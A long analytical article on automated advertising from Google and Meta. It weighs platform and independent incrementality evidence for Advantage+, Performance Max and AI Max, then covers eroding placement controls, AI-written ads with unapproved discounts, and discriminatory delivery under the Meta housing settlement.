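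EMARKETER's *Incrementality testing earns marketers' top trust* reports a Haus survey in which 60 percent of senior decision-makers said they trusted independent incrementality tests most, against 37 percent for the platforms' own reports. Haus sells such tests, so it had an interest in that result. Gordon and colleagues mention pressure inside companies to skip the control group so that the campaign reaches more people, and practical obstacles like this seem to hold advertisers back from testing, rather than a lack of trust in the tests.

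Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, used five years of bidding data to see how other firms responded to press coverage of eBay's experiments. Among firms that, like eBay, had no competitors advertising on searches for their names, about 11 percent stopped buying ads on those searches. The researchers found no increase in on-and-off spending that would suggest firms had begun running their own experiments.

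## Whether automated campaigns beat manual ones

Advertisers who haven't run their own tests have to rely on published results, many of which come from Google and Meta. The platforms' figures favour automation. Outside results are less favourable, but they are often based on different measures.

### What the platforms claim

Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in August 2022. Meta's *Introducing New Automation Tools to Increase Sales and Drive Growth* (2022) reported that, in 15 A/B tests, the new campaigns had a 12 percent lower cost per purchase than the advertisers' usual ads.

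Instagram's *BYLT Basics* describes a similar test from later that year. A clothing brand ran its six usual campaigns for one group of people and a single Advantage+ campaign for another, with the same photos and videos. The Advantage+ campaign's cost per purchase was 12 percent lower. The brand's team took this figure from Ads Manager, Meta's dashboard, so it is based on attributed purchases. The new campaign also pooled sales data that had been split among six campaigns. Merging the six campaigns by hand might have produced some of the same gain.

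The table includes later claims. The placement figure comes from PPC Land's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), the Performance Max figure from *AI Max Migration*, an article by the marketing agency Elevarus, and the latest figure from Search Engine Land (2026).

| Product | Claimed gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage+ shopping, 2022 | 12% lower cost per purchase | 15 A/B tests against usual ads |
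| Performance Max, 2022 | 12% more conversion value at the same or better ROAS | Moving from Smart Shopping |
| AI Max, 2025 | 14% more conversions or value at similar cost or ROAS | Google's internal data on non-retail advertisers |
| Full AI Max, April 2026 | 7% more conversions or value | Compared with search term matching alone, according to Ervin; non-retail |
| Advantage+ placements, 2026 | 11.7% lower cost per action | Meta's own average |
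| AI Max or Performance Max, July 2026 | 15% more conversions or value at similar ROAS | Google's average, from an earnings call |

Google and Meta report all of these figures using ordinary dashboard measures, which count attributed sales. Only some of the figures compare automation with anything close to manual advertising. Smart Shopping was already an automated campaign type, and the April 2026 figure compares two levels of AI Max. In June 2026 Meta also reported a return of $4.13 per dollar across more than a million campaigns, but without a comparison group, this can't show whether automation raised the return.

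Google claims a larger gain of 27 percent for campaigns that still rely mostly on exact and phrase match. Smarter Ecommerce's *The Ultimate Guide to AI Max for Google Search* (2026) finds it suspicious that Google claims the same 14 percent gain for both the number of conversions and their value. For broad match, Google had quoted 25 percent more conversions but only 12 percent more value, which suggests that looser matching brings in smaller sales. Google's main AI Max claims don't cover retailers such as the boot shop.

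A few of the platforms' claims do use the word "incremental", including Meta's figure of more than 20 percent for its Incremental Attribution setting. Think with Google's *How brands use AI Max Search campaigns* reports a 20 percent lift in "incremental conversions" at the software company ClickUp after it adopted AI Max. When Google's staff discuss AI Max, though, they often use the word for conversions from searches that a campaign's keywords didn't reach. Such a conversion is additional for the campaign, but the customer might have found the advertiser anyway through another of its ads or a free link.

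### Haus's tests of Advantage+

Haus, which sells regional holdout tests, has compared automated and manual Meta campaigns by the sales they caused. Its *The Meta Report* (2025) draws on 640 tests that its customers had run on Meta since the start of 2024. Some compared Advantage+ directly with manual campaigns, which Haus defines as any that weren't Advantage+. The average test lasted about 19 days, and Haus counted sales for about nine days afterward.

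| Measure | Advantage+ compared with manual |
|---|---|
| ROAS on Meta's dashboard | 2.4% higher |
| Incremental result halfway through the test | 9% higher |
| Incremental result at the end of the test | About equal |
| iROAS after the extra nine days | 12% lower |
| Share of brands with the higher iROAS | 42%, against 58% for manual |

(These iROAS figures cover sales on the brands' own websites.)

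Suppose the boot shop has a manual campaign with a reported ROAS of 4 and a true iROAS of 3.4. If Haus's averages applied to it, an Advantage+ campaign would have a reported ROAS of about 4.1 but an iROAS of about 3. If the owner switched, the dashboard would show a slight improvement, but the shop would lose money.

Manual campaigns gained nearly all of their lead after the test period. Sales in the nine days after it ended raised the measured return by 32 percent for manual campaigns and 17 percent for Advantage+. If the two had been level until then, this difference alone would have put Advantage+ 11 percent behind (1.17/1.32 ≈ 0.89). A tester who counted sales only through the last day would have found roughly a tie. Advantage+ was ahead halfway through the test, so a tester who stopped then would have recommended it.

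### Finding people who were already going to buy

Tyler Horner, who compiled the Haus report, suspects that Advantage+ is too good at identifying likely buyers, though he calls this speculation. In MediaCat UK's *Marketers best Meta's black box, report shows*, he compares a person who already has a 90 percent chance of buying with one who has a 10 percent chance. An ad can raise the first person's chance by at most 10 percentage points but could raise the second person's by much more.

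The example is too extreme to explain the result by itself. Very few people who see an ad for boots have a 90 percent chance of buying them, and an ad could still raise a 3 percent chance considerably. The more likely problem is the one in the Yahoo experiment, where bidding on the chance of a purchase caused fewer extra actions than bidding on the lift.

Pursuing likely buyers could also explain the timing. Someone who would have bought boots on the 20th may see an ad and buy them on the 8th. Halfway through the test, that sale looks incremental, but by the end the regions without ads have caught up. Manual campaigns may instead reach people who take a few weeks to decide. Either effect would make Advantage+ look better early on, and Haus's averages don't separate them.

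Some of Haus's other findings count against a simple version of this theory, in which Advantage+ did worse just because it spent more on existing customers. New customers accounted for 70 percent of the effect of Advantage+, compared with 65 percent for manual campaigns. Both kinds spent about 15 percent of their budgets on retargeting, or showing ads to people who have already visited the site or bought from it. But a new customer may still have chosen the product before seeing the ad, so a weaker version of the theory could still be true.

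### How much weight the 12 percent can bear

The 640 tests cover many questions about Meta, so only some compare Advantage+ with manual campaigns. Haus gives no confidence interval for the 58 percent. If 100 brands had made the comparison and the two types of campaign were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 58 to 42 would occur about 13 percent of the time.

Advantage+ also spent 18 percent less per day than the manual campaigns, which should have raised its average return, because an optimizer with less to spend can skip the most expensive sales. In the earlier example, where the lamp shop could buy one sale at each whole-dollar price, an 18 percent cut in spending would raise the average return by about 10 percent. By that reasoning, the manual campaigns would have had a larger advantage at equal budgets.

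But a smaller campaign gives the optimizer less data. When more than a dozen Haus customers with over 75 percent of their spending in one campaign type tried splitting it roughly equally between the two types, their iROAS fell by 18 percent on average. A brand that put most of its money into manual campaigns may therefore have given Advantage+ too little data to work well. Haus found that manual users were more likely than Advantage+ users to concentrate their budgets in one type.

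Counting sales outside a brand's own website narrows the gap between Advantage+ and manual campaigns. Among brands that also sold through channels such as Amazon or physical shops, Advantage+ produced additional sales in those channels worth 51 percent of its effect on website sales, compared with 43 percent for manual campaigns. If Advantage+ also trailed by 12 percent in website sales for these brands, the gap would shrink to about 7 percent once the other sales were included.

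The report also found that Meta under-reported the sales its ads caused by 15 percent on average when it counted only purchases within seven days of a click, contrary to the common belief that Meta always takes too much credit. This count leaves out people who saw an ad without clicking and bought later. For most of its comparisons, Haus used a broader count that also included purchases within a day of seeing an ad. The *Q1 2026 Ecommerce Ad Spend Benchmark* from the agency Common Thread Collective covers 299 online brands and similarly estimates that Meta campaigns aimed at new customers caused 13 percent more revenue than Meta reported.

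In the "manual" campaigns, Meta still set the bids and chose which eligible people saw each ad. Haus compared more automation with less, so its results can't show how either type of campaign would perform against one where people set the bids.

Haus has a commercial interest in these results too. The advertisers in this study spent an average of $14 million a year on Meta and had chosen to pay for testing, so the tests don't show how Advantage+ would perform for a small shop with few sales. Such a shop might gain more from the data Meta pools across advertisers, or it might lack the volume that Advantage+ needs.

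Haus does not advise advertisers to abandon Advantage+. Olivia Kory, its chief strategy officer, objected to people who took the report as proof that the product doesn't work, according to AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn't Always The Advantage (But It's Complicated)*. She also said the study didn't cover recent improvements to Andromeda, the system Meta uses to narrow down which ads a person might see, so Advantage+ may have improved since the tests.

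### Asking Meta for incremental sales

If Advantage+ does worse than manual campaigns because it shows ads to people who would buy anyway, Meta's Incremental Attribution setting should do better, since it optimizes for purchases that the ads cause.

In its 2025 report, Haus found that Meta's incremental attribution setting beat standard attribution in only 43 percent of a limited number of tests. A year later the result had reversed, according to Haus's *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026).

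Haus measured iROAS with experiments instead of relying on Meta's reports. For each comparison, it divided the iROAS under Incremental Attribution by the iROAS under the standard setting, so a ratio above 1 favours Incremental Attribution. It then averaged the ratios using the geometric mean, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out.

| | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
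| All brands | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 80% interval for all brands | 0.58 to 1.10 | 1.11 to 1.43 |
| Brands that sell only directly to customers | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| Brands that also sell through other channels | 0.76 | 1.02 |

In the second year, a typical brand got 26 percent more incremental revenue per dollar from the new setting. The first year's interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so Haus had never firmly established that the setting was worse. Both intervals are narrower than the usual 95 percent ones. Converting them to 95 percent, assuming the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, gives about 0.49 to 1.30 for the first year and 1.04 to 1.53 for the second. The second-year interval still excludes 1, but the gain could be as small as about 4 percent.

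Part of the improvement came from a change in which brands ran the tests. The averages imply that brands that sold only directly accounted for about a quarter of the weight in the first year's average and 70 percent in the second's. With the first year's mix of brands, the second year's average would have been about 1.10 instead of 1.26. Both groups improved, but brands with other sales channels only reached parity.

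The tests also differed in quality. Some ran both settings at the same time with equal budgets. Others measured a campaign that used Incremental Attribution and compared it with the same brand's tests of the standard setting, which may have run in a different season. Haus found no clear sign that a brand's results improved the longer it used Incremental Attribution, and it doesn't attribute the reversal to any single cause.

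The second-year results fit Horner's theory, since changing the optimizer's goal from purchases to incremental purchases seems to have raised the return. They don't show that automation with the new setting beats manual campaigns, because less automated campaigns might also benefit from a better goal. The 0.88 and 1.26 figures come from different brands and years, so multiplying them to get an 11 percent advantage for automation isn't reliable.

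LinkedIn has tried the same kind of change. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how much each possible action would change a person's behaviour, then allocates actions within overall limits. The system raised LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value by 7.2 percent.

*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) describes a less drastic fix that, like the previous one, kept the automation and changed what it counted. A company kept its existing attribution system but used experiments to correct the number of new users it credited to ads, then based its budgets on the corrected figures. The share of credited users who would have come without the ads (the cannibalization rate) fell by about 15 percentage points, though this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

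### Performance Max and searches for the brand

Haus has also run regional tests of Performance Max, but they compare two versions of the product, one that could show ads on searches for the brand's own name and one that could not. eBay's experiments give a reason to exclude such searches, since almost all the ad clicks it lost when it stopped advertising on them came through free links instead. The argument for including them is that they give the optimizer more sales to learn from.

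Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024) compared Performance Max campaigns that included the brand name with campaigns that excluded it. Each version brought in more incremental revenue in half of the experiments, but excluding the name produced 24 percent more on average because it won by larger margins. In the experiments that measured new customers, excluding the name always lowered the cost of acquiring them, by 19 to 60 percent. Brands whose average order was above $238 did better with their names included, perhaps because they made fewer sales and needed the extra data.

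One of Haus's customers, the kitchenware company Caraway, got a very different result. Including its name brought in 1.95 times as much revenue overall as leaving it out, and 1.75 times as much from new customers. Google's dashboard still overstated the results of the version with the name by 33 percent, but rejecting that version because of the overstatement would have been a mistake.

Common Thread Collective's benchmark shows how large the exaggeration can be on brand searches. Google reported a ROAS of 19 for these ads, but the agency estimated the incremental return at 5.7, which is less than a third of the reported figure but still much better than eBay's.

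Comparisons between Performance Max and keyword campaigns are weaker because they usually rely on Google's own count. Search Engine Land's *How to make search and PMax campaigns complement each other* describes an analysis of 2,000 accounts in which 45 percent of Performance Max's search terms also appeared in ordinary Search campaigns. Performance Max got more impressions on 61 percent of the shared terms, but Search had the better conversion rate 84 percent of the time.

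Google's auction, rather than random assignment, determined which campaign appeared for each of those searches, so the two campaigns may have reached different kinds of people who typed the same words. A campaign with a lower conversion rate can also be good value if its clicks cost less.

Performance Max usually meets or comes close to the return on ad spend (ROAS) that advertisers set as a target. Smarter Ecommerce found that campaigns typically reached 95 to 116 percent of their target ROAS, while the median target rose from about 4.7 to 6, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Responds To Comprehensive PMax Report*. But these figures are for attributed ROAS, which can include sales that would have happened without the ads, rather than incremental ROAS (iROAS).

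Google's *About Performance Max experiments* describes a more useful comparison, an "uplift" test of what happens when an advertiser adds Performance Max to its other campaigns. If the advertiser counts conversions across all its campaigns, sales that move from Search to Performance Max don't look like a gain. But the test still counts sales that would have happened without any ads.

### What AI Max adds to a search campaign

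In November 2025 Smarter Ecommerce reported that return on ad spend was 35 percent lower with AI Max than with other match types in more than 250 retail campaigns. PPC Land's *Independent tests show AI Max underperforms traditional match types* also describes a four-month test by the advertiser Xavier Mantica. AI Max cost him $100.37 per conversion, compared with $43.97 for phrase match and $52.69 for exact match.

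These comparisons put AI Max at a disadvantage because it mostly handles searches that the keywords missed. The most obvious searches go to exact match, so the remaining ones should cost more per sale. In Mantica's test, searches that only loosely matched his phrase keywords cost $97.67 per conversion, almost as much as AI Max. Much of the extra cost may therefore come from looser matching in general.

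Google similarly argues that additional conversions often cost more than those from a campaign's core keywords, according to Search Engine Land's *How to tell if Google's AI Max for search is actually working*.

Smarter Ecommerce's March 2026 analysis, again of more than 250 campaigns, was more favourable. At the median, AI Max brought in 13 percent as much revenue as the rest of the campaign, and each conversion cost 16 percent more. The median difference in ROAS was zero, though results ranged from 42 percent above the rest of the campaign to 35 percent below. Search Engine Journal's *What SMEC's Data Reveals About AI Max Performance* adds that only 22 percent of campaigns landed close to their ROAS target. The agency doesn't reconcile the median of zero with the 35 percent it reported earlier, which its podcast described as an average.

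Smarter Ecommerce calls it "a fantasy" to expect 14 percent more volume from a well-run campaign without a large loss of efficiency, but its own figures are more favorable to Google. If a campaign makes 100 sales at an advertising cost of $10 each, and AI Max adds 13 sales at $11.60, the average cost rises only to about $10.18, which most people would call similar. Google's claim about the average can therefore be true even though the additional sales are noticeably more expensive.

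The 13 sales in the claim may not all be additional. Smarter Ecommerce calculated its 13 percent by dividing AI Max's revenue by the campaign's other revenue, without checking what would have happened with AI Max off. About half of the AI Max users in its sample also ran both Performance Max and Dynamic Search Ads, which can match many of the same searches.

Daniliants' *What 23 tests reveal about Google AI Max performance* summarizes tests in which this overlap made a large difference. AI Max appeared to raise conversion value by 7 percent within a campaign, but the advertisers' other campaigns already covered 54 percent of the supposedly new searches. For accounts that already used broad match heavily, the real gain was about 3 percent.

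*About AI Max experiments* explains that Google's built-in test divides traffic and budget within a single campaign, so it can miss sales taken from the shop's other campaigns. If AI Max wins a search that the shop's Performance Max campaign would otherwise have won, the resulting sale counts as a gain for the tested campaign, even though the shop would have made it anyway.

With the same overlap, only about 6 of the 13 additional sales in the example would be new to the advertiser's account. Some of those 6 customers might have clicked a free link or come to the shop anyway. The advertiser would need a holdout test to find out how many, and neither Mantica nor Smarter Ecommerce used one.

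## What happens to requirements the goal leaves out

A holdout test measures how many sales the ads caused, but the boot shop's owner has other requirements that it doesn't measure. The ads shouldn't run beside material that would embarrass the shop or offer a discount the owner didn't mean to advertise. If the owner also rents out the apartment upstairs, the ad for it shouldn't reach white renters and miss Black ones, because that could be illegal.

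An optimizer that counts only sales doesn't take the advertiser's other requirements into account, and violating them sometimes improves its results. If most advertisers refuse to appear on a site, fewer bid for its ad space and the price falls. Each dollar spent there then buys more clicks, so an optimizer may well buy more of that space unless instructed otherwise.

### Limits, penalties and suggestions

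A hard limit removes options before the optimizer starts choosing. In the notation of the bidding problem, x is 0 for every auction on a forbidden placement, whatever the predicted value v or the price p. The shop's ad doesn't appear on those placements, though the shop may lose some sales as a result.

With a price penalty, the optimizer can still buy the placement but has to bid less for it. A 90 percent penalty cuts a normal bid of kv to 0.1kv, and the ad runs wherever that bid wins.

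A suggestion gives the system a first guess about who will buy, without excluding anyone or setting a price. The system can abandon that guess if later results contradict it. If the boot shop suggests women over 40 in Advantage+ audience and 25-year-old men turn out to buy more boots, the system can show the ads to the men.

A suggestion is enough when the owner has a hunch about likely customers. A penalty suits a placement whose orders are worth less than they appear to be, since orders worth a tenth as much justify a tenth of the bid. But a penalty doesn't suit harm that an ad does simply by appearing. If one appearance brings in v dollars on average and does h dollars of damage to the shop's reputation, it is worth v − h. Once h exceeds v, the right bid is zero, which only a 100 percent reduction can produce.

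Dashboards also make limits look worse than they are. By the optimizer's own measure, the best result available with every placement open is at least as good as the best result with some closed. Meta claims that automatic placements cut the cost per action by 11.7 percent. One would expect roughly that result whether or not the exclusions were worth having, because cost per action doesn't include what the exclusions protected.

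### How Meta's exclusions became discounts

Until October 2025, when an advertiser excluded a placement such as Audience Network, which puts Meta's ads in other companies' apps and websites, Meta spent nothing there. That month, Crochat (2025) announced in *Introducing Limited Spend on Excluded Placements in Marketing API* an option for sales and leads campaigns that let Meta's system put up to 5 percent of spending into each excluded placement when that was likely to improve performance.

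The option was on by default in Ads Manager, according to PPC Land's *Meta pushes spending 5% on excluded placements for sales and leads campaigns*, so an advertiser who wanted to exclude a placement completely had to find the checkbox and clear it. Developers who created ads through Meta's programming interface had to request the option. The 5 percent limit applied to each excluded placement separately, so if the boot shop spent $1,000 a month and excluded six of Meta's roughly 25 placements, up to $300 could go to places the owner had ruled out.

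In August 2026 Social Media Today reported that Meta was warning some advertisers that it would remove the placement option. Bram Van der Hallen, a Belgian marketer who tracks changes to Meta's ad tools, wrote on 25 August that the control was disappearing from some accounts, though he hadn't seen this himself. PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%* notes that Meta's help pages still described manual selection as available that week.

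By October Meta had published guidance on the removal. According to *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* (Hutchinson, 2026), it covered campaigns for sales, leads, app promotion and engagement, while awareness and traffic campaigns kept the control for the time being. *Meta Removes Placement Exclusions* (Nirav R., 2026) adds that advertisers in the affected campaigns also lose the option to exclude devices and operating systems. Meta was still rolling the change out in November and had given no completion date.

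Affected advertisers instead get value rules, a feature that can raise a bid by up to 1,000 percent or cut it by up to 90 percent. The rules cover seven placements: the feeds, Stories and Reels of Facebook and Instagram, and Audience Network as a whole.

| Setting for one unwanted placement | Most it can receive from a $1,000 budget |
|---|---|
| Full exclusion, standard until October 2025 | $0 |
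| Exclusion with limited spend, the Ads Manager default from October 2025 | $50 |
| Bid cut of 90%, in campaigns affected since August 2026 | No fixed maximum |
| Block on the whole ad account, still available for a few placements | $0 |

The account-wide block is a hard limit, and a campaign keeps its Advantage+ status when the advertiser uses it. But it covers only four placements, by Jon Loomer Digital's count, including those on Audience Network, Marketplace and Facebook's right column. An agency that runs several clients through one account can't apply the block to just one of them. Advertisers used to be able to exclude Facebook search results, but now they can neither block them nor adjust bids for them, as they can for seven other placements, so an advertiser who objects to them may have no control. Meta offers filters and lists of blocked publishers for avoiding unsuitable content,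 but warns that it "can't guarantee that all content and publishers will be compliant".

The shop could keep its exclusions by running a traffic campaign, but the system would then optimize for visits instead of purchases. In the experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues, optimizing for clicks raised the median cost per incremental customer by about 31 percent. Meta's own figure, taken at face value, implies that manual placements raise the cost per action by only about 13 percent. The comparison is rough, because only the first figure counts incremental customers, but it suggests that keeping an exclusion has become considerably more expensive.

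### What a 90 percent cut prevents

Suppose the optimizer would bid $1 for a click on Audience Network, and a value rule cuts the bid to 10 cents. The effect depends on other advertisers' bids. The table assumes that prices on Audience Network are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, that the winner pays the runner-up's bid, and that the optimizer's general bid level stays the same.

| Highest price on the placement | Share of clicks won at $1 | Share won at 10 cents | Fall in clicks | Fall in spending |
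|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | 5% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 cents | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 cents | 100% | 100% | None | None |

The cut nearly excludes a placement where clicks are expensive, but it may do nothing where they are cheap, as they are likely to be on an unpopular placement. Spending also falls faster than clicks, so an owner who checks only spending will underestimate how often the ad still appears.

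The cut is a percentage, so a high enough prediction can offset it. The heat pump company's optimizer bid $3 for a click from the script that filled in forms and 60 cents for a click on an ordinary site. Cutting the first bid by 90 percent leaves 30 cents, which is still half its bid for a click on the ordinary site, which might come from a homeowner.

The rest of the system can also undo some of the cut. If the budget limits the campaign, spending less on Audience Network leaves the campaign under budget, and a feedback loop like the one Korenkevych and colleagues describe then raises bids everywhere, including on Audience Network. The order of the rules also matters because, according to PPC Land, only the first applies when a person fits several value rules. Suppose the boot shop's first rule raises bids by 20 percent for women over 40, and its second cuts bids on Audience Network by 90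 percent. For a 45-year-old woman using an app in the network, the shop's bid rises by 20 percent and the cut doesn't apply.

This matters little if the owner merely thinks Audience Network is poor value. But a bank with a legal reason to keep its ads out of certain apps needs zero appearances there, and a bid cut can't guarantee that. Even the 5 percent option gave the bank a maximum it could show a compliance officer.

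### Where Google's search partners put the ads

Google also sells search ads on other companies' sites, called search partners, and Performance Max buys space on them, among other places. Advertisers were angry after the research firm Adalytics published findings about where those ads had been running. Hostetler, in *Tackling Google's Enhanced Transparency and Control updates*, writes that Google's placements on search partners, YouTube and display sites had violated advertisers' brand safety exclusions.

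If that is right, the problem was more serious than the one on Meta. Meta replaced a hard limit with a weaker control and documented the change, while ads from Google's customers would have run in places they had excluded. Advertisers who can't see where their ads ran can't discover this, which may be why an outside firm had to raise the matter.

Google responded by reporting how many times Performance Max had shown an ad at each location on search partners, YouTube and display sites, and by offering permanent opt-outs for the whole account. Hostetler, of the media consultancy Ebiquity, calls this a step in the right direction but not "game-changing", because the reports leave out clicks, cost and conversion value.

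For an owner who minds being seen on a gambling site, the number of appearances is the right thing to count, and cost hardly matters. The missing columns matter when the owner decides whether to leave the search partner network. If the report shows 40 appearances on gambling sites out of 50,000 on search partners, the owner still can't tell whether the network brings in one sale a month or 20. Ebiquity, a consultancy, tells its clients to leave because it has rarely found that search partners provide any value. That advice is based on experience rather than an experiment, but an advertiser whose report has no sales column has little else to go on.

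### Words the advertiser didn't write

Advertisers can use a feature called text guidelines to restrict what Google's software writes in their ads. Google introduced the feature in September 2025 and made it available worldwide on 26 February 2026. According to Rijo, each campaign can have up to 25 excluded terms and 40 messaging restrictions. A messaging restriction is an instruction in ordinary language, such as not to name competitors.

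Suppose the shop's boots can cope with a shower but aren't waterproof. The owner can exclude the word "waterproof", and software can enforce that limit strictly by checking each draft for the word. But the ad could still promise to keep your feet dry in any storm. A rule against claiming that the boots are waterproof would also cover that promise, provided the software recognizes it as the same claim. This broader rule therefore depends on the judgement of the system it is supposed to restrain. Using both rules is sensible, and an owner who can't tolerate a mistake can turn off the automated writing.

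Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*, reports that Meta's tools took offers from a shop's website and displayed them in its Facebook and Instagram ads, even though the shop had turned promotions off on the ad it copied. The tools were following a second setting, in a separate tool called Commerce Manager, that allowed Meta to use any offer it detected. Van der Hallen, who found the problem, says that advertisers can prevent it by changing that setting.

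An optimizer that counts either purchases or revenue will favour an ad with an unwanted discount if the discount raises both, even if it lowers profit. Suppose the boot shop has a 20 percent offer on its site for returning customers, and Meta shows it to everyone. If the chance that a click leads to a sale rises from 3 to 4.5 percent, revenue per click rises from $3 to $3.60. But profit per sale before advertising falls from $40 to $20, so profit per click falls from $1.20 to 90 cents.

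Advertisers also bear more of the risk than they used to. Meta's earlier terms made them responsible for what its AI tools produced only when they chose to use those tools, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). Adweek reads the October terms as dropping that condition. A business accepts the terms just by continuing to advertise. The agency Exverus had already pulled live ads to remove changes made by Meta's tools.

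### Neutral settings and skewed audiences

In every case so far, the advertiser stood to lose, but with the apartment above the boot shop, the harm falls on people who never see the ad.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested whether Facebook's delivery could skew an ad's audience when the advertiser hadn't asked for it. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, gave the ads in each comparison the same target audience, and recorded who saw them.

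Budget alone changed who saw an ad. Viewers of the same ad were more than 55 percent men when the budget was very low and less than 45 percent men when it was high. Advertisers value some groups of users more than others, so a low-budget ad loses the auctions for the people in greatest demand, who in this case seem to have been women.

The content of the ad mattered far more. Ads about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80 percent male, while ads for cosmetics could reach one that was over 90 percent female. To test whether this happened because Facebook adjusted delivery based on who clicked, the researchers made some pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Delivery still differed depending on the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook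 had probably classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

The researchers then ran ads for real jobs and housing, optimized for clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job ads was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi company ads was 75 percent Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72 percent Black, while others with the same targeting and budget reached one that was about 51 percent Black. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe their own ads, not housing or job ads in general.

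A fairly small difference in predictions can cause a large skew. Suppose Facebook predicts that men are twice as likely as women to click on an ad for a lumber job, and that the price of reaching a person of either sex is equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to well above the bids. An optimizer that bids in proportion to the chance of a click bids twice as much for each man as for each woman, so it wins auctions for men twice as often. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible, two-thirds of the people who see the ad are men.

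This skew is the same divergent delivery that distorted the landscaper's A/B test, but its consequences are more serious. Facebook had already agreed, in settling an earlier lawsuit, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or sex. But the ads in the experiment had neutral targeting settings, so that restriction couldn't have prevented the skew.

### A limit on the outcome

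After an investigation by the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Justice Department sued Meta over the outcome itself on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. At its 2026 rate, Meta earns that much from ads about every 15 seconds. For housing ads, Meta also stopped using Special Ad Audience, a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience.

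The more demanding part of the settlement was new software called the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who are eligible to see a housing ad under the advertiser's settings with the people who actually see it. Variance is the difference between the two groups. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 42 percent of the viewers, the variance for sex is, roughly speaking, 8 percent.

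In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets that rose in stages. By the end of that year, for what the department called the vast majority of housing ads, variance had to be no more than 10 percent in

- 91.7 percent of the ads for sex,
- 81.0 percent of the ads for estimated race or ethnicity.

An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, independently computed the variance for each housing ad in the first reporting period. In a later report, Guidehouse also checked how Meta sampled the eligible audience, counted the times an ad appeared, and estimated race. For the race estimates, Meta used BISG, a standard method that infers a person's likely race or ethnicity from their surname and where they live.

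These estimates can hide part of a gap. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two groups and that the method puts 80 percent of each in the right one. A true gap of 15 percentage points then appears as 9, because the people it puts in the wrong group partly cancel out the difference. An ad like that would pass. (The 80 percent is invented, and the real error depends on the group and the place.)

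The targets also leave out a lot. Nearly one ad in five could exceed the 10 percent limit for race, and the targets don't limit by how much. If half the eligible audience was male, the lumber ad had a variance of about 40 percent for sex, and housing ads that lopsided could still run as long as there weren't too many of them. The complaint also covered religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets covered only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. The settlement dealt only with housing, so it wouldn't have applied to the lumber ad itself.

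The system compares an ad's viewers with its eligible audience, so it would also reproduce any bias in the audience the advertiser chose. If a landlord could make only men eligible, only men would see the ad and the variance would be zero. The settlement closes this gap by barring Meta from offering housing advertisers any targeting option that directly describes or relates to a protected characteristic. This ban does not prevent bias in delivery, which the system addresses.

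### Why housing ads got an audit

Discrimination was much harder to measure than the other requirements. Meta knows which placement carried each ad, so an auditor could check an exclusion by confirming that the ad never appeared in the excluded placement. Checking the housing ads for discrimination meant estimating the race of millions of people and agreeing on how large a gap to tolerate.

The law explains this better. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing ads regardless of what the advertiser or platform wants, and the government could sue Meta to enforce it. Under the settlement, Meta had to give Guidehouse and the Justice Department whatever information they needed to verify compliance, and the court would resolve any dispute over what that included. The boot shop has no such power. As PPC Land observes, choosing placements on Meta was a product feature, never a contractual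 right, and Meta could withdraw it.

There is a reasonable case for treating discrimination in housing ads and brand safety differently. Discrimination law sets one standard for everyone, but no court could set one for brand safety, because a site that embarrasses one advertiser may be a bargain for another. An unhappy advertiser can also move its budget to another company, whereas a tenant who never saw an ad doesn't know there is anything to complain about. These are good reasons for the government to police housing ads first, but they aren't reasons to oppose placement exclusions, which let each advertiser set its own standard without involving a court.

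The housing limit also depended on the court because it was set to expire when oversight ended on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended oversight, the settlement has not required Meta since then to meet the targets or show anyone its figures. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five compliance reports, the most recent from late 2024. To learn whether housing ads now reach the people eligible to see them, an outsider would probably have to buy ads and test this directly, as Ali and colleagues did.

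## Which reports and controls advertisers lost and regained

Advertisers can check their campaigns only with the reports and settings that Google and Meta choose to offer, and have no court-backed reviewer like Guidehouse. Both companies have removed some reports and settings since 2014. Google has also added many, including those described in its *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* (2025).

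Seeing what an optimizer does is different from controlling it. A report shows the boot shop's owner a decision after the optimizer has made it. A keyword or a priority directs decisions in advance, but leaves the optimizer some room for interpretation. An experiment tests what difference a setting makes, and a veto stops the optimizer from doing anything the owner has ruled out.

The table sorts the main changes by these four uses. "Gained" includes tools that older campaign types already had but Performance Max lacked when it launched in 2021.

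| Use | Tool | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Google searches that few people make | Lost | September 2020 |
| See | Google searches that showed the ad but brought no click | Gained | September 2021 |
| See | Search partner sites where Performance Max ads ran | Gained | March 2024 |
| See | Search terms in Performance Max | Gained | 2025 |
| See | Results by channel in Performance Max | Gained | 2025 |
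| See | Clicks and cost for each headline, picture or video in Performance Max | Gained | 2025 |
| See | Budget, audience and network reports in Performance Max | Gained | March 2026 |
| See | Source of each match, page, headline and description in AI Max | Gained | October 2026 |
| Direct | Google exact match limited to the keyword itself | Lost | 2014 to 2018 |
| Direct | Google phrase match limited to the words in the keyword | Lost | 2014 to 2021 |
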